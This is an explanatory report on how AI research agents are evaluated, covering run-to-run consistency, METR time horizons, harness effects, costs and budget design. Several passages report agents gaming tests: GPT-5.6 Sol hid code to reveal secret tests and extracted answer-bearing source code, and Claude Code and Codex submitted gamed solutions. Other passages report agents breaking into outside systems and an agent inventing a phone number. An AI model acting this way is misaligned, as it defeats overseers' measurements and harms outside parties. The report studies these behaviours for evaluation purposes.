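The disagreement rates come from 40 samples that each agent analysed three times, and they correspond to outcome consistencies of 0.76, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.07. Qwen3-32B's conclusions were therefore almost as variable as coin tosses. Its disagreement rate follows from Liu's report that all three runs agreed on 45% of the samples without a signal and 15% of those with one. All four agents were overconfident when they predicted a win. Their probabilities also showed little discrimination, since they added almost nothing to the yes-or-no predictions.

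Runs that agreed with each other were not always correct. In samples without a signal, Opus's three runs agreed 80% of the time, yet its first runs wrongly predicted a win in 34% of them. When Liu told the agents to predict a win only if the evidence passed a 5% significance test, the false alarm rate fell to between 0% and 3% for the three commercial agents. But Sol's detection rate for real signals also fell, from 59% to 6%. An agent that nearly always answers "no" will look very consistent if its evaluator doesn't also measure how many real signals it misses.

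Liu also tested a kind of robustness by adding one sentence about earlier research. Opus predicted a win in 32% of samples when the sentence described success as very unlikely, and in 61% when it described a genuine signal. For Terra, the figures were 34% and 87%. Unlike a paraphrase, the added sentence contains new information, so a careful researcher would give it some weight. But the agents had the same 700 months of data in each case, and Terra's shift of 53 percentage points is hard to justify with one unsupported sentence.

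In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran a larger test of estimated effects. In almost 5,000 runs, agents analysed one of three datasets with a fixed hypothesis and a fixed quantity to estimate. An AI auditor rejected a third of the runs as invalid. Even among the remaining runs, some found a positive effect and others a negative one on a question about television news and political views. The runs used four 2025 models and five sets of instructions, some of which encouraged the agent to look for support for the hypothesis, so the spread is wider than one agent with neutral instructions would produce.

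In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) traced such differences to their causes. They had 150 Claude agents test six hypotheses on ten years of stock market data. For trading volume, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points of growth per year. Whether the agent measured volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variance, and among agents that made the same choice, that range was at most 0.25 points. Growth in dollars and growth in shares are different quantities, so much of this apparent inconsistency was not a contradiction.

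In *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026), an agent wrote 30 research plans from the same instructions, and the plans overlapped substantially but not completely. The researchers then fixed the plan and checked whether the agent obtained the same physical values each time. An evaluator who runs both tests can tell whether an agent chooses different methods or carries out the same method unreliably.

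Gao and Xiao also tried to make their agents agree. Written reviews by other AI agents left the spread of estimates almost unchanged. The spread shrank sharply when the agents saw the five top-rated reports, largely because they copied the reports' methods. Agents that learn from each other's work, or from a shared example, can therefore score higher on consistency without better evidence for their conclusions. To prevent this, evaluators have to keep repeated runs isolated, as Gao and Xiao did after agents in trial runs found and copied other agents' results.

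## Task length and the required success rate

The length of task an agent can complete depends on the success rate required. METR expresses this as a *time horizon*, the task length at which an agent succeeds at a given rate, such as 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. Agents that succeed are usually several times faster, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for four hours.

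### From human times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the easiest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. Repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a financial program run 30 times faster takes eight hours. The suite also includes the RE-Bench problems.

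The method has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people succeed in 2 and 8 hours, the length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. If nobody succeeds, a researcher estimates the length.
2. Each agent attempts each task about six to eight times, and every run counts as a success or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets a threshold that represents human performance.
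3. For each agent, METR fits a curve that predicts the success rate from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

If *t* is the length of a task, the curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

This is a logistic function of log *h* − log *t*. The success rate is one half when *t* = *h*, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of *h* and β that make the observed results most probable, and gives each task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks.

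Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*, which METR (2026) writes as *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β). The 80% horizon is therefore *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours and a β of 1 has an 80% horizon of one hour. With a β of 0.5, it would be 15 minutes.

### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. The success rate on a task of length *t* is then 2^(−*t*/*h*), where the 50% horizon *h* is the agent's half-life, as in radioactive decay. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

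A constant failure rate fixes the ratio between any two horizons. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. One possible reason for a constant failure rate is that a long task consists of many steps, any of which can ruin the attempt, and agents rarely recover from a mistake.

Ord judged that his curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as the logistic one, with one fewer parameter, but he didn't test this formally. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. People's success rates fell more slowly with task length than his curve predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. People may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or the data may combine people of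 different ability.

The constant-failure-rate model is less accurate for later agents. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. A constant failure rate would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes. On a larger suite, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, which would imply an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, but METR's figure was just over one hour.

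### Tasks of equal length differ in difficulty

Ord anticipated one explanation, that each task may have a constant failure rate but some tasks may be harder than others per minute of human work. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 18 hours on 60% of tasks and 29 minutes on the other 40%. At 27 minutes, its overall success rate is 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.52 = 0.80. At 4 hours 49 minutes, it is 0.6 × 0.83 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.50. These half-lives are invented, but they reproduce Opus 4.5's 80% and 50% horizons. A user of such an agent would learn more from knowing which group a task belongs to than from knowing its length.

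Real results show a similar division. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always solved around a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined whether task length alone determines the chance of success, using results from 26 models. If it did, all of a model's runs at a task should have the same outcome in about 60% of cases, but the actual figure was 83%. They also estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results and found that it hardly increased as the time humans needed rose from 2 to 30 minutes. An increase in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than one from 30 minutes to 5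 hours, although both are tenfold.

Some of the gap between the two horizons comes from the fitting method, though. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's runs on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, the model's 80% horizon rose to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A software mistake also flattened the curves until METR corrected it in March 2026, and Opus 4.5's 27-minute horizon was calculated before the correction.

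At 99%, the choice of curve determines almost everything. All three curves below give Opus 4.5 the same 50% horizon:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 93 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Two groups of tasks, as above | 27 minutes | 1 minute |
| Logistic, with β = 0.58 | 27 minutes | 7 seconds |

No existing suite can show which is right. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If broken tasks limited every agent to 98%, every measured 99% horizon would be zero. This gap is serious for anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

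### Horizons from different suites

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its original suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The 50% horizons of some of them, in minutes with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
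| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

GPT-5's measured horizon grew by 55% when the task suite changed, although the model was the same. Anyone who compares one model's old figure with another's new one could therefore mistake the change of suite for progress. The measured growth rate also depends on the suite. After 2023, horizons doubled every 165 days on the original tasks and every 131 days on the new ones.

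After the March correction, Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on Time Horizon 1.1. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June, had a horizon of about 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40 hours) under the usual scoring rules. The two models' intervals overlap too much to rank them.

In November 2026, METR published a new version of its time horizon chart. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. The full title of METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Horizons from the expanded task set belong in a separate column from those above.

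### Why long horizons are unreliable

METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on Time Horizon 1.1. It added the warning in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the results. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30. When an agent solves most of the longest tasks, the data no longer show where its success rate falls to 50%, so the estimated horizon depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

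The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. By METR's analysis, about 80% of these estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest estimates are more likely to be overestimated than underestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best agents. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

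Accounting for failed human attempts has the opposite effect. If someone gives up after eight hours, the task probably takes longer than eight hours, but METR's averages include only successes. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. METR left failures out partly because people often failed for reasons that don't apply to agents, such as boredom or a payment scheme that rewarded giving up early.

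A few tasks can also have a large effect on the measured horizon. When METR removed the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done so well on the RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. This is a good reason to distrust any single horizon, but a weaker reason to reject the trend. If every human time were too long by a factor of two, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The doubling time would change if the people who attempted the long tasks were more skilled than those who attempted the short ones, but we can't tell from the published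 data whether they were.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

How cheating is scored can matter even more than the choice of curve. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the agent exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

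| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

The 270-hour figure is nearly seven weeks of full-time work and nine times as long as the longest task in the suite, so it comes entirely from extending the curve. Leaving out the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong agent. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

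As in PostTrainBench, counting cheating as failure shows what a user can expect but may understate the agent's ability. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often agents cheat, so another evaluator could get a different result on the same tasks.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

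### From tidy tasks to research

Even a precise horizon would apply only to tasks like those in the suite. These tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions, and come with a program that scores the result. Kwa and colleagues rated most of them on 16 features of messier work, such as an environment that changes on its own or mistakes that can't be undone. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. They estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

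Among tasks of the same length, each additional point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. If this trend stayed linear, a research paper with a score of 9 would have a success rate about 47 percentage points below that of a typical task in the suite ((9 − 3.2) × 8.1). But this extrapolates beyond the data, and Kwa and colleagues chose features they expected to cause agents trouble, so the penalty may be exaggerated.

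METR also found that agents improved about as fast on messier tasks as on tidy ones. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks shorter than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups. Messiness may therefore shorten the time horizon without slowing its growth, at least within the range METR tested.

Familiarity with a project also greatly affects how long a task takes. METR had contractors resolve some issues in its own software, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Agents' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of work by someone who knows the project. This is a rough guide at best, because the comparison used only a handful of issues and models from 2024. It is still relevant to research, because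 a scientist usually brings months of background to each new experiment.

Horizons also vary by field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter.

The November update includes direct tests of research judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. This result means more if the same staff would have called many human proposals useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result resembles that of the shadow evaluations, in which agents did all the engineering but wrote papers that the experts rejected.

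### Real research tasks at OpenAI

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons measured on benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do on real work. He compares them with OpenAI's record of the tasks its researchers gave to agents. At an 80% success rate, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implied, and fell behind the forecast in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. Naam concludes that the gap between forecasts and real work is growing, and cites data from Google as further evidence.

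Part of the gap may arise because METR's task lengths reflect how long people new to a project take, while a company may classify a task by how long its own experienced staff would take. This could explain why OpenAI's horizons are shorter, but if the ratio between the two times is constant, it wouldn't explain why those horizons grow more slowly.

Slower growth could result from the selection effect described earlier, because researchers may give better agents harder tasks of the same length. Naam's data can't separate this effect from a real slowdown.

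METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed doesn't refute Naam's argument. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveat that the index behind the estimate measures easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress on those tasks could have doubled in speed while progress on messy ones was much slower. Naam's argument also doesn't cover Anthropic, which, as he points out, has not released comparable data.

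OpenAI could test for the selection effect by giving every new model the same set of past research tasks, with their original files and instructions. If success rates rose quickly on this set but stayed flat in daily use, the likely cause would be that researchers were delegating harder tasks. If both stayed flat, Naam's explanation would be much more convincing. The company would have to include tasks that its researchers had kept for themselves, and have experts grade the results that no program can check.

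## Choosing between more tasks, longer tasks and more runs

Giving every new model the same set of past research tasks, as has been suggested for OpenAI, would be expensive, because a single run can take days and an expert has to grade the result. Hardly any evaluators can afford many tasks, long tasks and repeated runs together, and which to give up depends on what they want to learn.

### Limits on a run

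Before dividing the budget, the evaluator has to set the conditions of each run, because the score holds only under those conditions. They are the time, the computing power for experiments, the spending on the model, the harness, internet access, the human help allowed, and the rule for ending the run.

A time limit favours agents that respond quickly or divide the work among helpers. A limit on computing power favours agents that can learn from small experiments. A spending limit favours cheap models, and a small change in the limit can alter the result. In FrontierMath Erdős, an attempt ends when the agent proves or disproves the conjecture, spends $300 or works for 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra's two official solutions cost $218 and $247, so a limit of $200 might have reduced its score to zero. Epoch AI didn't count a third solution from the same set of runs, which cost $405.

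That run could exceed $300 because the harness undercounted Astra's spending. OpenAI hadn't yet published the model's prices, so the harness used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which are about half as high. The failed attempts had actually cost $545 to $572 each. Epoch AI later counted only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices, but it couldn't correct for the undercount's effect on the agent's behaviour. When Astra had spent $300, its budget display still showed about $140 left, and it might have worked differently if the display had been accurate.

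If agents can choose when to stop, their scores partly measure persistence. The Erdős harness removes this factor by keeping the agent working until it succeeds or reaches a limit. The evaluator must also decide what happens at the limit. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a test in which an agent that exceeds its token limit must submit its work as it stands. A rubric can give partial credit for such unfinished work, so an agent does better if it keeps a usable draft.

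Internet access lets an agent work as it would for a user, but the risk of contamination grows as more answers appear online. *Thoughts on causal isolation of AI evaluation benchmarks* points out that a test without internet access no longer measures the agent that people use. Epoch AI lets agents search the web when they work on its collection of open mathematics problems, but has them work on unsolved Erdős problems offline, with 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Evaluators now also have to isolate the test environment for safety, because agents under test in 2026 broke into outside systems, as in the Hugging Face incident that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mentions.

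If people help an agent only by clearing obstacles unrelated to the task, a success still shows what the agent can do, but if they suggest methods or point out mistakes, it shows what the agent and its helpers can do together. Kapoor and colleagues summarize an experiment in which Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex tried to train a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to work as a general-purpose computer. Both failed on their own and submitted solutions that gamed the task, but Claude Code succeeded with human guidance.

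### How much the harness matters

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching only the harness changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. These are 2025 models, and the differences in newer comparisons range from almost none to much larger than these.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that switching harnesses changed a model's pass rate by at most 8 points, and most of the differences were small enough to be chance. But the number of tokens per solved task varied up to 40-fold. Under a tight spending limit, an agent in a harness that uses more tokens would run out of money sooner and could score lower as a result. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long tasks in several languages, the gap between a model's best and worst harness ranged from 0 to 22.5 points, and no harness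 was best for every model.

Stronger models may depend less on the harness, but the evidence is mixed. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 33.6% to 53.6%, while those of Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. However, one of the largest differences occurred with one of the strongest models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in one that uses OpenAI's own memory features, both at maximum reasoning effort. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The better result also cost less, $17,332 instead of $26,098.

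A harness seems to matter most when it removes something the model relies on. Otherwise it may affect consistency more than peak performance. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 36 AI research and engineering tasks with limits of 2 to 12 hours. When they moved GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code from Claude Code to each model's own harness, the results became steadier but the best of three runs hardly changed, so an evaluator who reported only the best runs would have missed the effect.

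### One common harness or each developer's own

A common harness gives every model the same tools and memory, which makes it easier to attribute differences in scores to the models, but it may still favor some models. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), which pairs ten models with seven harnesses, Kimi K3 scored about 7 points lower in Claude Code than the model's and the harness's average scores would predict. Li and colleagues used Claude Code, an Anthropic product, as their common harness, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came first. The ranking stayed the same when GPT-5.5 and Kimi used their own harnesses, which is somewhat reassuring.

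*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that evaluators should use the settings of OpenAI's real products. Retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public puzzles from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. The model no longer had to work out the game again before each move.

This is a good argument if the goal is to measure what a customer would get. But a developer can tune its harness to a particular test, which makes the score a weaker guide to how well the agent would do on other work. Epoch AI therefore recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what is currently possible.

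Comparing scores from different harnesses is a serious mistake. When Astra was released, many reports compared its best score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own coverage did too. Astra scored 99.9% on the harness with OpenAI's memory features, but 62.7% on the standard harness, where Sol scored 7.8%. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses with clear labels. Evaluators of research agents should do the same if they can afford it.

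### What evaluations have cost

Model spending ranges from less than $2 per run on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to $3,000 in the shadow evaluations. Epoch AI puts the official Erdős run at roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem. That figure matches 68 attempts at the $300 limit, but spending was undercounted, so the actual bill must have been nearer $37,000. All attempts together cost $220,000 or more, which is at least $44,000 for each of the five solved problems. Some of that money paid for evidence of failure on 56 other problems, where all 172 attempts were unsuccessful.

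*AstaBench* (2025), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, reports cost and score together for agents tested on more than 2,400 problems in literature review, programming, data analysis and complete research projects. Its leaderboard marks the *Pareto frontier*, the agents for which no other agent scores higher at the same or lower cost. Showing cost alongside score prevents developers from hiding the expense of simple tricks, such as having the agent answer many times and take a vote. Ai2 also recalculates every agent's cost from its logged token use with a single price list, so later price cuts don't distort the comparison.

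In the first results, the same simple harness scored 31% at $0.04 per problem with GPT-5 mini and 20% at $0.03 with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Price per token was a poor predictor of total cost. Gemini Flash cost between a sixth and a tenth as much per token as o3, but an agent using it cost four times as much per problem as one using o3 and scored half as high, because it took more steps or got stuck in loops. It must have used roughly 24 to 40 times as many tokens.

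These models are all old, but the same reasoning applies to newer ones. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.739 at about $90 per run. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.663 at $16.50 per run, but the best of its three runs averaged 0.772. A user could pay $49.50 for three GPT-5.5 runs, keep the best one, and get a better result than from a typical Opus run. This works only when a verifier can identify the best run, as it could on these tasks.

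The iOS app experiment by Kapoor and colleagues shows how much the total cost of a run can depend on incidental choices. Claude Opus 4.6, in the OpenClaw harness, built a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy and submitted the app to Apple in 45 minutes, for about $25. The whole run cost about $1,000 because the agent then checked every five minutes for the ten days Apple took to approve the app. Partway through, the agent cut the cost of checking from $35 to $3 an hour without being instructed to. Setting up the agent took another $50 and eight hours of human work. The $25 figure is the relevant one for estimating what each further app would cost a spammer, but anyone repeating the experiment would need to budget for the full amount.

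People stepped in five times, but only once for something the agent should have managed, when it couldn't find login details it already had. The other four interventions concerned Apple's requirements or faults in the test setup. Under a rule that allowed no help, the run would have failed. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers, which the team noticed only later.

### Dividing $30,000

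Suppose an evaluator has $30,000 and a supply of finished tasks. She can pay for ten runs at $3,000 or 250 runs at $120, including grading in both cases. Each run either succeeds or fails, and the agent succeeds about half the time. For the third design in the table, half of the variance lies between tasks, as it did for one agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested. The variance formula given earlier then yields these standard errors:

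| Design | Standard error of the success rate | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| 10 long tasks, one run each | 0.158 | Modest differences between agents; how often the agent would succeed again on the same task |
| 250 short tasks, one run each | 0.032 | Whether the agent can carry out a long project; whether it is consistent |
| 50 short tasks, five runs each | 0.055 | Whether the agent can carry out a long project |

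If an agent succeeds in five of ten long runs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 82%. Even if it failed all ten, the rate could still be as high as 26%, compared with 1.2% after 250 failures. Comparing two agents leaves only five long runs for each, and without pairing, the standard error of the difference in success rates is 0.32. Graded scores could reduce this uncertainty. If rubric scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean over ten runs would have a standard error of 0.06.

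The 250 short runs answer a narrower question precisely. Of Astra's 14 successful attempts at Erdős problems, only two cost less than $120, and both were on the same problem. All 14 cost less than $1,400. With a limit of $120 per attempt, Astra would probably have looked almost incapable of solving such problems, however often the evaluator ran it. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had several days left to try a new approach and didn't, and a short run would have ended too early to show this.

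Mixing short and long runs avoids the main drawbacks of using only one kind. With 200 short runs and two long ones, the standard error for the short tasks rises only from 0.032 to 0.035, and the evaluator may learn from the two long logs how the agent goes wrong on bigger projects.

So far the tasks have been free. If they are, one run on each of many tasks always gives the most precise average. But tasks can take experts weeks to write, and then repeated runs become better value. The number of runs per task that gives the smallest standard error for a fixed budget is

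√[(cost of a task × within-task variance) / (cost of a run × between-task variance)].

For agent A from the earlier example, whose results never vary within a task, one run per task is enough. For agent B, whose results vary only within tasks, the evaluator should write few tasks and repeat them many times. If the two variances are equal, a new task costs $480 and a run costs $120, the best number is √4 = 2. For $30,000, she could then have:

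- 50 tasks with one run each, for a standard error of 0.071;
- 41 tasks with two runs each, for 0.068;
- 27 tasks with five runs each, for 0.075.

These are so close that she may as well choose five runs, which also tell her how consistent the agent is.

### Four trade-offs

Cost isn't the only reason an evaluator can't have everything.

| Trade-off | Favouring the former | Favouring the latter | Partial solution |
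|---|---|---|---|
| Realism or repeatability | A live test includes real reviewers and accounts, but nobody can recreate it exactly | An offline test is the same for every agent but leaves out unexpected events | A frozen, dated collection of papers for agents to search, as in AstaBench |
| Openness or agreement between graders | Experts can reward an unexpected approach but often disagree | A proof checker always gives the same verdict but covers few fields | Conditions that experts write before the run |
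| Secrecy or outside checking | Developers can't train on the tasks, but outsiders can't find the errors | Anyone can find errors, and any developer can train on the tasks | A public sample, a private remainder and an independent auditor |
| Depth or sample size | Long runs and close reading explain failures but give imprecise rates | Many short runs give precise rates but little explanation | Many short runs and a few long ones |

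First Proof, which Epoch AI contrasts with its own Erdős test, shows how much human reviewing an open-ended evaluation can require. Its problems come from mathematicians' unpublished work, and agents answer in ordinary mathematical prose. Thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each, so they wrote between 78 and 117 reviews. They could consider novelty and exposition, and could ask for revisions to a flawed proof instead of rejecting it. Each new system requires another round of reviews, whereas the Erdős checker needs no referees.

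Secrecy can hide errors for a long time. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* recounts how IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. A developer outside the project discovered that the test environment contained the software's full history, including later repairs, and that the model had read the solutions there. No outsider could have found this in a secret test. Keeping part of a test private is still useful because, if both parts are equally hard, a much higher score on the public part suggests the model has seen those tasks.

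### Designs for three purposes

For **early warning**, the evaluator wants to know whether any agent can do a task at all. The best-case design described earlier, with few tasks, generous limits and recorded human help, suits this. She should also use the best available harness and test it beforehand. Repeating one task is better than trying several once each, because a 20% chance of success per attempt gives a 67% chance of at least one success in five attempts. If the agent succeeds, the people affected may need to know before the public does. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it.

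For **tracking progress**, consistency between years matters more than realism. Every model should get the same tasks, harness and limits. The tasks should vary in difficulty so that the test doesn't saturate quickly, but *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that this leaves few tasks at each level and makes the results noisier. If the evaluator improves the harness, she has to rerun older models. Epoch AI did this for key models in February 2026, when a major upgrade to its SWE-bench Verified setup raised scores significantly. She also has to deal with contamination. Epoch AI can drop the Erdős problems solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. The 17 solutions it had listed by late October would leave 51 problems.

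To decide **whether to rely on an agent**, a company should test the exact product it would use, on its own tasks, with the help and supervision it would provide. The service that hosts the model can also affect the results. The Decoder reports that GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on a science test through some providers and below 40% through others, partly because of cut-off responses and similar faults. The company should also include the cost of supervision when it compares agents.

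To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 2% of the time on such tasks, a company also needs about 149 runs in a row without a failure. This costs about $18,000 at $120 per run and $447,000 at $3,000 per run. Few companies will pay for that much testing on projects that take days, so most will have to keep checking the agent's work after they start using it.
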